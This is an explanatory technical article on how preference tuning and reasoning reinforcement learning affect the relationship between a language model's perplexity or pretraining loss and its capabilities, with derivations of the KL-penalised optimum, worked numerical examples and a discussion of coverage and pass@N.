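# What RLHF and reasoning reinforcement learning do to the link between perplexity and capability

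## Perplexity, pretraining loss and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers train these models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and code, and researchers can score it by how well it predicts text it has not seen. Among models that have only been pretrained, those with better scores also tend to answer more exam questions correctly and write more working code.

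Hardly anyone uses a model in that state, though. The assistants people talk to have also gone through post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. Some of it rewards answers that people prefer, and some rewards correct solutions to problems that a program can check. Neither reward depends on predicting human text well, which raises the question of whether prediction error still indicates what the finished model can do. The answer matters for capability monitoring, which tracks what a model can do in order to decide when it needs closer testing or stronger safeguards. Measuring prediction error takes little compute, and developers can do it during pretraining, long before anyone tests the finished model for a dangerous skill.

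### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

The table below shows invented probabilities that a model might give each actual next token as it reads "The cat sat down."

| Token | Probability | Penalty in bits (−log₂) | Penalty in nats (−ln) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| cat | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| down | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Whole sentence | 1/16,384 | 14 | 9.70 |

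The penalty is zero when the model is certain of the right token and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty per token, here 14/5 = 2.8 bits, or 1.94 nats. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7. The model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

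Both numbers depend on how a model cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model treats "sat down" as one token and gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1 in 16,384. It predicts the sentence equally well, but its 14 bits are spread over four tokens, which gives 3.5 bits per token and a perplexity of 11.3. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total by the size of the raw text. The sentence takes up 17 bytes, so both models score 14/17, or 0.82. *Parameter Golf* (2026) converts an ordinary loss figure to bits per byte by dividing the loss in nats by ln 2 times the average number of bytes per token. For the first model, which has a loss of 1.94 nats and averages 3.4 bytes per token, this gives 1.94/(0.693 × 3.4), or 0.82 again. Some researchers use bits per character, which works the same way.

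The 14 bits also have a physical meaning. Arithmetic coding, a compression method that gives shorter codes to more probable text, could use this model's probabilities to store the sentence in about 14 bits, against 136 bits for the raw text. That ratio is 10.3%. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, rank models by it under the name compression rate, and their best model, Gemma-4-31B, averages 6.0% over 14 kinds of newly published text. (The figure leaves out the space needed to store the model itself.)

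A loss figure also means little until one knows which text produced it. If text comes from a source with distribution q and the model's distribution is p, the expected loss splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the unpredictability of the source, and no model's loss can fall below it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the source's. Both terms depend on the text, so two models can rank differently on different kinds of text. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B compresses news better than Qwen3-8B-Base (8.01% against 8.61%) but C++ code worse (3.94% against 3.63%).

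### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining produces a base model by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the training corpus. The base model's cross-entropy on held-out text of the same kind is its pretraining loss. Later training does not change this number, because it is measured on the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but trains the model to predict a much narrower range of text, namely example responses written by people or by other models. Developers usually compute the loss only on the response, not on the prompt.

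Preference tuning changes the training objective itself. People, or an AI system in their place, compare two responses and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a KL divergence penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Neither objective rewards accurate prediction of ordinary text, such as a news article, unless developers mix such text back into training.

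Reasoning RL replaces the judge with a checker. The model samples answers to a mathematics or coding problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built a miniature of this pipeline out of chess, which makes the objectives easy to see:

- They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games.
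- For SFT they used puzzles, each with a reasoning trace of possible continuations followed by the best line. They left the opponent's moves out of the loss, since the model does not have to choose those.
- In the RL stage the model received a reward of 1 if every one of its moves matched the solution, and 0 otherwise.

A long line of moves gets no reward if its last move is wrong. The reward also does not depend on the probability that the final model would give to an ordinary human game.

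Researchers report the results of reasoning RL as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves one time in ten, pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. Models with the same average pass@1 on a test can have very different average pass@k. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@16 of almost 1. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has 0.5 on both. Theorists study a related property called coverage, which is how reliably a model gives good responses enough probability to appear within N samples.

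### The link among base models

It isn't obvious that better prediction should go with better test scores. A model's score on a question depends on the probability it gives to the right answer, while pretraining loss averages over every token of every document, most of which have nothing to do with the question.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the link between loss and capability by training more than 30 models from scratch. All the models used the same English and Chinese corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and differed mainly in size and amount of training text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested each one on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted score against loss, the points for all three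 sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if both had reached the same loss.

The rank correlation between loss and score (Spearman's, where −1 means that lower loss always goes with a higher score) was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene. It was weaker, −0.804, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, because every model performed at chance (25%) until its loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared on a Chinese exam and on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. It remained when Du and colleagues repeated the exam analysis with smoother measures, such as the probability on the correct choice. Even in this clean setting, someone who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have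 predicted no improvement on these tests.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models without most of that control. The models came from many organisations and differed in tokenizer, architecture and training data. The study compared their scores on 12 benchmarks with their bits per character on recent text matched to each skill, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for programming and mathematics papers for mathematics. Average score fell almost linearly as average bits per character rose, with a Pearson correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

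The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill being tested, as when they compared mathematics scores with how well the models predicted web text, or knowledge scores with how well they predicted code. They also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because the probabilities those models gave to benchmark questions suggested that they had seen such questions in pretraining. The exclusion seems fair, but it shows one way a base model can score well without predicting text any better.

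Neither study covers tuned models. Du and colleagues prompted their models without fine-tuning them, and noted that instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and on mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues excluded tuned models because they considered them "no longer general-purpose compressors". They also cited a common belief that a model learns its intelligence in pretraining and that alignment leaves it relatively fixed. They wrote this in April 2024, before reasoning RL became a routine part of training.

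Later work still finds the link but suggests it is much messier. In the newest and largest check, Tan and colleagues ran 80 base models on text from July 2026 and found a rank correlation of −0.884 between compression rate on technical text and MMLU accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.942 to −0.783. Model size would by itself produce much of this correlation, because bigger models do better on both measures. A curve fitted to size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in overall compression rate. The matched-loss comparisons of 2024 are better evidence that loss carries information beyond size.

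Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) made a similar comparison in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some on fresh text and some on repeated or paraphrased text, and found that average benchmark accuracy followed a single curve against validation loss. Models this small score near chance on harder benchmarks, so there they measured how well the model predicts the reference answer, and again found a single curve. This second result is weaker because it relates validation loss to another measure of text prediction rather than to accuracy.

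The linear relationship has held up less well. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the 2024 method to newer code models and found no clear correlation. Some developers now include instruction data in pretraining, which inflates benchmark scores, while other base models lose points for badly formatted answers. After briefly training the models to even out the formatting and testing them on a broader set of coding tasks, they found a strong correlation (Pearson −0.956) between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. This means each further cut in bits per character raises the score by more than the last.

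Loss predicts performance on single tasks even less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The choice of validation text could even reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one pretraining corpus looked better than another when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on program code. These findings are compatible with the 2024 results, which concern well-trained models, averages over many tasks or models that share a corpus. But they mean that the link between lower loss and higher capability holds on average, and is a poor basis for predicting any particular skill.

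*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a pretraining setting that keeps the network's weights small, and compares models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss were usually more accurate after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss was sometimes less accurate than one with higher loss.

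### Two claims and three quantities

Post-training raises two separate doubts about the link, and people often run them together.

Claim A is that a tuned model's perplexity on human text no longer tracks its usefulness. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) provides a typical example. On about 80 million words of web pages, books, papers and code, the base model Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 9.9 per word, and Meta's chat version of it has 13.9. That increase is almost four times the improvement from moving to the 13-billion-parameter base model. By perplexity, then, the chat version is far worse, even though it is the one built for people to use. But if tuning raised every model's perplexity by the same factor, perplexity could still rank tuned models against each other, and claim A would hold only for comparisons between base and tuned models.

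Claim B is that a base model's pretraining loss does not predict its capability after reasoning RL. This is trivially true in one sense, because a developer can run RL on the same base model for a day or a month and get different scores, so loss alone cannot determine the final score. The interesting version of the claim is that loss does not predict which of two base models will do better under the same RL recipe. In their chess experiments, however, Shen and colleagues found that loss does predict pass@1.

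Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose three base models have pretraining losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 nats, and the same RL recipe takes them to 40%, 50% and 60% on a mathematics test. Claim B is false in this case, because loss predicted the models' order perfectly. Claim A is still true if preference tuning leaves the same models with perplexities of 9, 12 and 10 on human text, while users find the third most useful and the first least. Claim A is false and claim B is true if tuning barely changes the perplexities and users' ratings follow them, but the first model overtakes the others under RL because its corpus contained more worked solutions.

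Claim A concerns the deployed model's perplexity on human text, and claim B concerns the base model's pretraining loss. A third measurement, perplexity on model-generated text, is often called simply perplexity, but it doesn't bear directly on either claim. *CompressionBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents can shrink language models, uses it to check whether a shrunken model still behaves like the original. The original model writes continuations, and the benchmark measures both models' perplexity on them. The three original models have per-token perplexities between about 1.7 and 3.2 on their own continuations.

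Figures that low reflect how little the model's output varies, not how well it predicts human text. When a model scores text that it sampled from its own distribution, q and p are the same, so the KL term vanishes and only the model's entropy, which measures that variation, remains. A model that answered every prompt with the same sentence would reach a perplexity of 1 on its own output, the best possible score.

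## Theory of why reward training raises loss on human text

If one response earns more reward than any other, a model trained only to maximize average reward would learn to give that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A collapsed model gives zero probability to everything else people might write, so its loss on human text is infinite. The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this collapse, and with the penalty one can calculate how much the loss rises.

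### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y after prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that response. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best π in a few steps:

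1. Written out, the KL divergence is the average of ln π − ln π₀ over the tuned model's own responses. The whole objective then becomes a single average, J(π) = −β E_π[ln π − ln(π₀ exp(r/β))].
2. The product π₀ exp(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), turns it into one. Call the result π⋆.
3. The objective is now J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π⋆). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π⋆.

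The optimum is therefore

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

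Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard this inheritance as a flaw. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 70 to 30, the reward model matches that split exactly, and the starting model already recommends coffee 90% of the time. With β = 1, the tuned model recommends coffee about 95% of the time, which overstates the majority view even though the reward model is accurate.

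### The change in loss

Because loss is a negative log-probability, taking logs of the optimum and averaging over text from some source p (the role that q played in the previous section) gives the change in loss:

ΔL = ln Z − E_p[r]/β.

This is in nats per response, for one prompt. The first term is the same for any text, and the second lowers the loss for text that receives reward.

Suppose first that the text comes from the starting model, so p = π₀. Then Z is the average of exp(r/β) over that text. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so ln Z is at least E_p[r]/β and the loss cannot fall. The change in loss, ΔL, equals KL(π₀‖π⋆), which is zero only if every response earns the same reward.

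A good base model's distribution is close to that of human text, so there is reason to expect loss to rise on human text too, though this is not guaranteed. If the average reward for human text were just 0.05 higher than for the starting model's own text, the rise would be 0.2 nats smaller at β = 0.25.

The loss falls whenever the text's average reward exceeds β ln Z. This threshold equals the objective's value at the optimum, which is the tuned model's average reward minus the KL penalty. So if human text has the same average reward as the tuned model's own responses, it becomes easier to predict, unless training changed nothing.

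*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of this form designed to lower the loss. A pretrained language model is kept fixed, and a second network is trained to tell real continuations of a passage from those written by the language model. The second network's score is the reward, with β = 1. A perfect score would equal ln(p/π₀), so Z would equal 1 and the loss would fall by KL(p‖π₀), the largest fall possible. In practice, perplexity fell on books and news, and human raters preferred the combined model's text. Reweighting a model by reward can therefore improve prediction, but the loss rises when the reward favours something other than resemblance to human text.

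### A worked example

Suppose raters like direct answers, which make up a tenth of the starting model's responses to a prompt. Direct answers earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.25.

The weight on a rewarded response is exp(1/0.25) = e⁴, or about 54.6, and the weight on any other is 1. This gives Z = 0.9 + 0.1 × 54.6 = 6.36. Rewarded responses now have a total probability of 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86. Since ln Z is 1.85 and the original text has an average reward of 0.1, the loss on that text rises by 1.85 − 0.1/0.25 = 1.45 nats per response. For a 100-token response, that is 0.0145 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 7 to about 7.1.

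The share of direct answers from this model has gone from one in ten to almost nine in ten, a change that any user would notice but someone tracking perplexity could easily miss. The choice between two kinds of response is a single decision, and it adds the same number of nats to the total loss whether the response runs to 20 tokens or 2,000. Because perplexity is based on the average loss per token, a large change in behaviour can raise it very little.

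The average also combines two opposite changes. Loss rises by 1.85 nats per response on the unrewarded nine-tenths and falls by 2.15 on the rewarded tenth. If 46% of the responses in the human text were direct answers, these changes would cancel and perplexity would stay the same.

The example works in the other direction too. The table keeps everything the same except β.

| β | Probability of the rewarded kind | KL(π⋆‖π₀), which training penalises (nats) | KL(π₀‖π⋆), the rise in loss on the original text (nats) |
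|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 6.70 |
| 0.02 | over 0.9999 | 2.30 | 42.7 |

The model's behaviour barely changes between the last two rows, but the rise in loss is six times as large. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it averages over the tuned model's responses, while the loss averages over the original text. Responses that appear in the original text but that the tuned model never gives therefore add a great deal to the loss and nothing to the penalty.

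*ARMOR* (2026), a study of stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, tracked both divergences and reported the same asymmetry in practice. Under the usual penalty, models dropped some of the starting model's valid reasoning paths, and KL(π₀‖π) ended up much higher.

### Where the formula stops

The formula describes responses to the prompts used in training. Perplexity tests usually score web pages, books or news, to which training applies neither the reward model nor the KL penalty. The same weights produce both sets of predictions, so training on prompts also changes the predictions for web pages, by an amount the formula can't determine. This spillover may well account for most of the change that perplexity tests measure. Llama 2's perplexity per word rose from 9.9 to 13.9 after chat tuning. That is a rise in loss of 0.34 nats per word, many times the per-token rise in the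 worked example. But a smaller β could produce a rise that large on trained prompts, so its size alone doesn't identify the cause.

Some of the rise in loss may also come from SFT, because reinforcement learning in RLHF normally starts from a fine-tuned model, π₀, that already differs from the base model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats old and new behaviour as two separate clusters of text, where w is the share of its probability that a model gives to the old cluster. With SFT on new examples only, the loss includes a term ln(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest at w = 0, so minimising the loss removes the old behaviour however well the model had learned it. Reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour keeps it. Real text doesn't fall into two neat clusters, so this result gives a reason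 to suspect SFT but doesn't measure how much of the rise it causes.

Real training doesn't reach the optimum either. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target distribution from the problem of approximating it, and point out that π⋆ may be a distribution no network can represent. Stopping early usually means a smaller rise in loss than the formula predicts. But a model can come very close to the best value of the objective and still have a much higher loss than the formula predicts. In the worked example, a group of unrewarded responses makes up 6.4% of the original text and has a probability of 1% at the optimum. If training made the group a thousand times rarer still, the objective would drop by about half a percent, while the rise in loss would go from 1.45 to 1.88 nats.

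Training can also narrow the range of responses within each kind, although the optimum would leave that range unchanged. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits KL(π₀‖π) into one term for the shift between correct and incorrect responses and a term for changes within each group, weighted by the group's initial probability. Suppose the direct answers came in ten equally likely phrasings, and training put 91% of their probability on one phrasing and 1% on each of the others. Users who got direct answers would mostly see the same wording, but the loss on the original text would rise by only another 0.19 nats per response, because direct answers were rare before training.

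### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their InstructGPT models, OpenAI's instruction-following versions of GPT-3, did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests after reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm). With a few examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's score on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0.

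Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the objective:

E_π[r − β ln(π/π_SFT)] + γ E_pretrain[ln π].

The new term is the model's average log-probability on pretraining documents, so an update that makes such text harder to predict lowers the objective. In each training step, the team computed the PPO gradient and a next-token gradient on random text from GPT-3's training data, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8, and added the two. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. With the extra term, the SQuADv2 score recovered to 69.9. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, PPO had lowered the score from 35.3 to 27.8, and PPO-ptx raised it to 33.3. Raters liked the responses about as much with the extra term as without it.

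In the worked example, a larger β would have the same effect as the pretraining term, since both pull the same probability back towards 0.1. But Ouyang and colleagues got a different result when they raised β to 100 times its usual value of 0.02 in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring the KL divergence from GPT-3 itself. The test scores never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. Spillover would explain this, because the KL penalty holds the model in place on responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term acts directly on the kind of text where the damage occurs.

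Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis suggests that replaying old examples inside a KL-penalised objective makes training steadier without changing its optimum, whereas adding old text to a likelihood objective moves the optimum so that the model retains some of the old behaviour. PPO-ptx also moves the optimum, because its extra term is a likelihood.

The remedy is only partial, and it requires more compute. With four pretraining examples per episode, the pretraining loss often still rose during training. The team settled on eight, which doubled the training time. In preliminary experiments, 32 gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. How far the loss rises therefore depends partly on how much compute a developer is willing to use to prevent it.

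### Whether acting conflicts with predicting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, suspect that better training methods will not remove the conflict. A base model picks each token from the range of things people might plausibly write, and the risk of an incoherent token grows with the length of the response. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being incoherent, a 500-token response would contain at least one such token more than 99% of the time, and the model would then build on that mistake.

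Planning ahead only helps if present choices have some control over what follows, and when a model writes a long answer, most of what follows is its own later output. A model trained to reach a goal therefore does better if it narrows its future choices to ones it can foresee. Li and colleagues found signs of this in RLHF models, which reused long identical phrases across separate answers to the same prompt. But a good predictor of human text has to keep some probability on every continuation that people might write. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade off planning ahead against predicting human text.

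A model has only one distribution over continuations of a given prompt. If human continuations vary and the reward favours a few of them, no distribution can both minimise loss on human text and maximise reward.

However, perplexity tests and chats mostly involve different contexts. A chat model's input contains markers that show where a user's turn begins, and the argument doesn't rule out a network that narrows its predictions after those markers but keeps them broad on a news article. Most simply, a developer could keep both the base model and the tuned one, and send documents to the base model and chats to the tuned one. The pair would predict as well as the base model and act as well as the tuned one, but the developer would have to store two networks. Li and colleagues themselves suggest a similar combined system.

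The argument therefore depends on the condition of fixed capacity, and the severity of the trade-off depends on how much the two tasks compete for the same weights, which Li and colleagues don't estimate. If this competition is the main cause, the rise in loss should shrink as models get larger, other things being equal. The InstructGPT results also suggest that much of the damage is avoidable, since mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost test performance with little effect on raters' preferences.

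Li and colleagues found that the tuned models predicted even chat data worse than their base models did. This fits Li and colleagues' view better, since neglect of web text wouldn't explain it. The result is still compatible with the loss formula if the human-written chat responses earned less reward than the threshold β ln Z, which seems plausible because the model was optimised for the reward and the human responses were not.

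Research on agents offers some evidence that acting and predicting can improve together. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), reinforcement learning on predicting an environment's responses raised a model's prediction accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the model also became a better agent. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) compares small models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models that predicted the next state, with or without a separate plan, beat models that only planned.

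It is less clear that the better predictions caused the gains. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained agents on the wrong observations, taken from elsewhere in the same environment. These agents' prediction accuracy was 15.3% to 61.6% lower than with the correct observations, but they still did substantially better than the base model on the tasks. These experiments also involve predictions that conflict little with reward training, because a command or a pushed box usually has one definite result. Predicting that result well requires spreading probability over far fewer possibilities than predicting human text does.

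## Theory of why pretraining loss does not fix what reinforcement learning can reach

Reasoning RL learns from the model's own attempts. If none of its sampled solutions to a problem is correct, they all get a reward of zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the base model gives a correct answer enough probability to appear among the samples drawn. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this probability directly. It is an average, and two models with the same average can give a correct answer very different probabilities. This is the theoretical case for claim B, that a base model's pretraining loss does not predict its capability after reasoning RL.

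### Two models with the same loss

Suppose every problem in a set has exactly one correct answer, and the text used to measure loss always gives that answer. The answers then have zero entropy given the problems, so a model's loss on them equals its KL divergence from the data.

Model A gives the correct answer a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, on every problem, so its loss is always 5 nats. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on 90% of the problems, for a loss of 0, and e⁻⁵⁰ on the rest, for a loss of 50 nats. Its average loss is also 5 nats.

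| Samples per problem | Problems model A solves | Problems model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 100 | 49% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

Model A's probability of solving a problem at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − e⁻⁵)ᴺ, and it overtakes model B at 341 samples. More samples don't help model B, because its chance of solving one of its hard problems on a single attempt is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Even a billion attempts at such a problem would almost certainly all fail.

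Suppose both models are trained with the same RL recipe, with 64 samples per problem. Model A finds at least one correct answer on about 35% of the problems in the first pass, so it has correct answers to learn from. Model B has nothing to learn from because its samples are all right on the easy problems and all wrong on the hard ones. RL could take model A close to 100% and would leave model B at 90%, even though model B started out far more accurate.

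### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that separates these two models. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where the prompt and response come from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better.

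The KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile describes the ratio's tail. For model A the ratio is e⁵, or about 148, on every problem, so its profile is 1 for every N up to 148 and 0 after that. Model B's profile is 0.1 for every N from 2 up to e⁵⁰.

The number N corresponds roughly to a sampling budget. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a checker or reward model picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M ln(1/ε) samples bring the success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the success rate of the responses being covered. They also prove that for any model, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of that rate by at least half of Cov_2N. In this sense, good coverage is both sufficient and necessary for best-of-N to work well. Coverage and best-of-N performance match only up to constant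 factors, so model A can have a Cov_100 of 1 and still solve 49% of the problems with 100 samples.

The guarantee still holds if only one in ten of the data's responses to a prompt is correct, but it then requires ten times as many samples and allows ten times the error.

### What a low loss guarantees

A low KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that, for N of at least e,

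Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

One way to derive it is as follows:

1. Let X be the log-ratio ln(π/π̂) for a response from the data. Its mean is the KL divergence.
2. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be large when its mean is small, but only if the quantity is never negative, and X can be. The quantity X + e⁻ˣ − 1 never is.
3. The mean of e⁻ˣ is the total probability that the model gives to responses found in the data, which is at most 1. So the mean of X + e⁻ˣ − 1 is at most the KL divergence.
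4. Whenever X is at least ln N, this quantity is at least ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e). Markov's inequality then gives the bound.

However, the KL divergence in the bound is for the whole response, and it tends to grow with length. For a model whose loss is 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, which raises perplexity by 1%, the table shows how large N must be before the bound guarantees a Cov_N of 0.1 or less.

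| Response length in tokens | KL divergence in nats | N required |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 403 |
| 500 | 5 | about 10²² |
| 5,000 | 50 | about 10²¹⁸ |

The guarantee is vacuous for reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. A better proof wouldn't fix this, because model B, whose KL divergence is 5 nats, comes very close to the limit. Its profile stays at 0.1 until N passes 5 × 10²¹. Model A has the same KL divergence but needs an N of only 149, so you can't tell from the loss alone which case you are in.

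### An experiment in which loss improved and coverage worsened

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a start, a target and eight layers of four nodes in between. Most nodes were dead ends. Two of the layers offered a choice between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node, so each graph had four valid paths, and the training data showed one of them.

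The rule for choosing that path depended on the type of graph. In 90% of the graphs, the path went through the odd-numbered node in odd-numbered layers and the even-numbered node in even-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. A model could in principle work out the type from the prompt, but this required a calculation using half the nodes in the graph, which was too hard for it to learn.

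The team first trained a model on an even mix of these two types and a third, in which the path was chosen at random from the valid ones. They then trained it on the 90/10 mix for 50,000 steps. KL divergence fell throughout, but the coverage profile improved only at first, while the model was learning both types, and then got worse as the model assigned less probability to the rarer type. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence did not have the best pass@N.

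A simplified version shows why this happens. Suppose the model has narrowed the options to two paths and can't tell which type of graph it has.

| Probability on the common type's path | Average KL divergence (nats) | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cov_8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% | 0.1 |

Moving from the first row to the second halves the KL divergence and greatly improves the first answer, but makes eight attempts less likely to include a correct one. The conflict is fairly mild here because the rarer path keeps a probability of 0.1, so more samples would soon find it. Chen and colleagues designed the task to produce this conflict, so it shows that loss and coverage can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do in ordinary pretraining.

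A second experiment varied the number of layers from 8 to 24. About 6% of the graphs were too hard to learn from the data available. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length because the model lost more nats on each hard graph. The coverage profile stayed about the same because each hard graph counts as one failure, however badly the model does on it.

### Why next-token training usually improves coverage

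*The Coverage Principle* proves, as its main theorem, that the model that best fits the training text tends to have good coverage, even when its KL divergence is large.

Because the loss is logarithmic, a model that gives a training response less than 1/N of its true probability loses at least ln N nats on that response relative to the true distribution. A model that did this on many responses would fit the data noticeably worse than the true distribution, so it couldn't be the best fit. The resulting bound on Cov_N shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and part of it also shrinks as N increases. The bound doesn't explicitly depend on response length.

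The extreme case is a model with infinite loss. Suppose an event happens in one of every 1,000 cases on average and the training data has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the event never appears in the data, in which case the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model fails to cover only 0.1% of cases, so Cov_N is 0.001 for every N from 2 upwards.

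This helps explain why base models with lower loss are usually more capable. Training that lowers loss also tends to improve coverage, and coverage may be much better than you would expect from the loss. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to determine coverage from the loss.

It also rests on several assumptions:

- Some model in the class being trained matches the data distribution exactly. The 90/10 graph experiment violates this in practice, since the model couldn't learn to tell the types apart, so the experiment and the theorem don't contradict each other.
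- Training finds the best-fitting model. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, Chen and colleagues could prove results only for a simplified linear model, and there coverage can get worse with response length. Normalising the size of each update removes this dependence. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect coverage too.
- Pretraining and post-training use the same kinds of prompts, and the data already contains good responses to them.

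The definition is also stricter than reasoning tasks require, because it measures the model's coverage of whole responses, including the reasoning, whereas a checker usually tests only the final answer. A model could assign very low probability to every written solution in the data and still often reach the right answer through different reasoning.

Researchers also cannot compute the coverage profile exactly for ordinary text, because that would require the true probability of each response, so they have to estimate it. The same is true of KL divergence, which is why researchers compare models by loss instead.

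### From repeated sampling to reinforcement learning

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but RL changes the model it samples from, so a model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response. During training with REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO builds, the probability of that response drops almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

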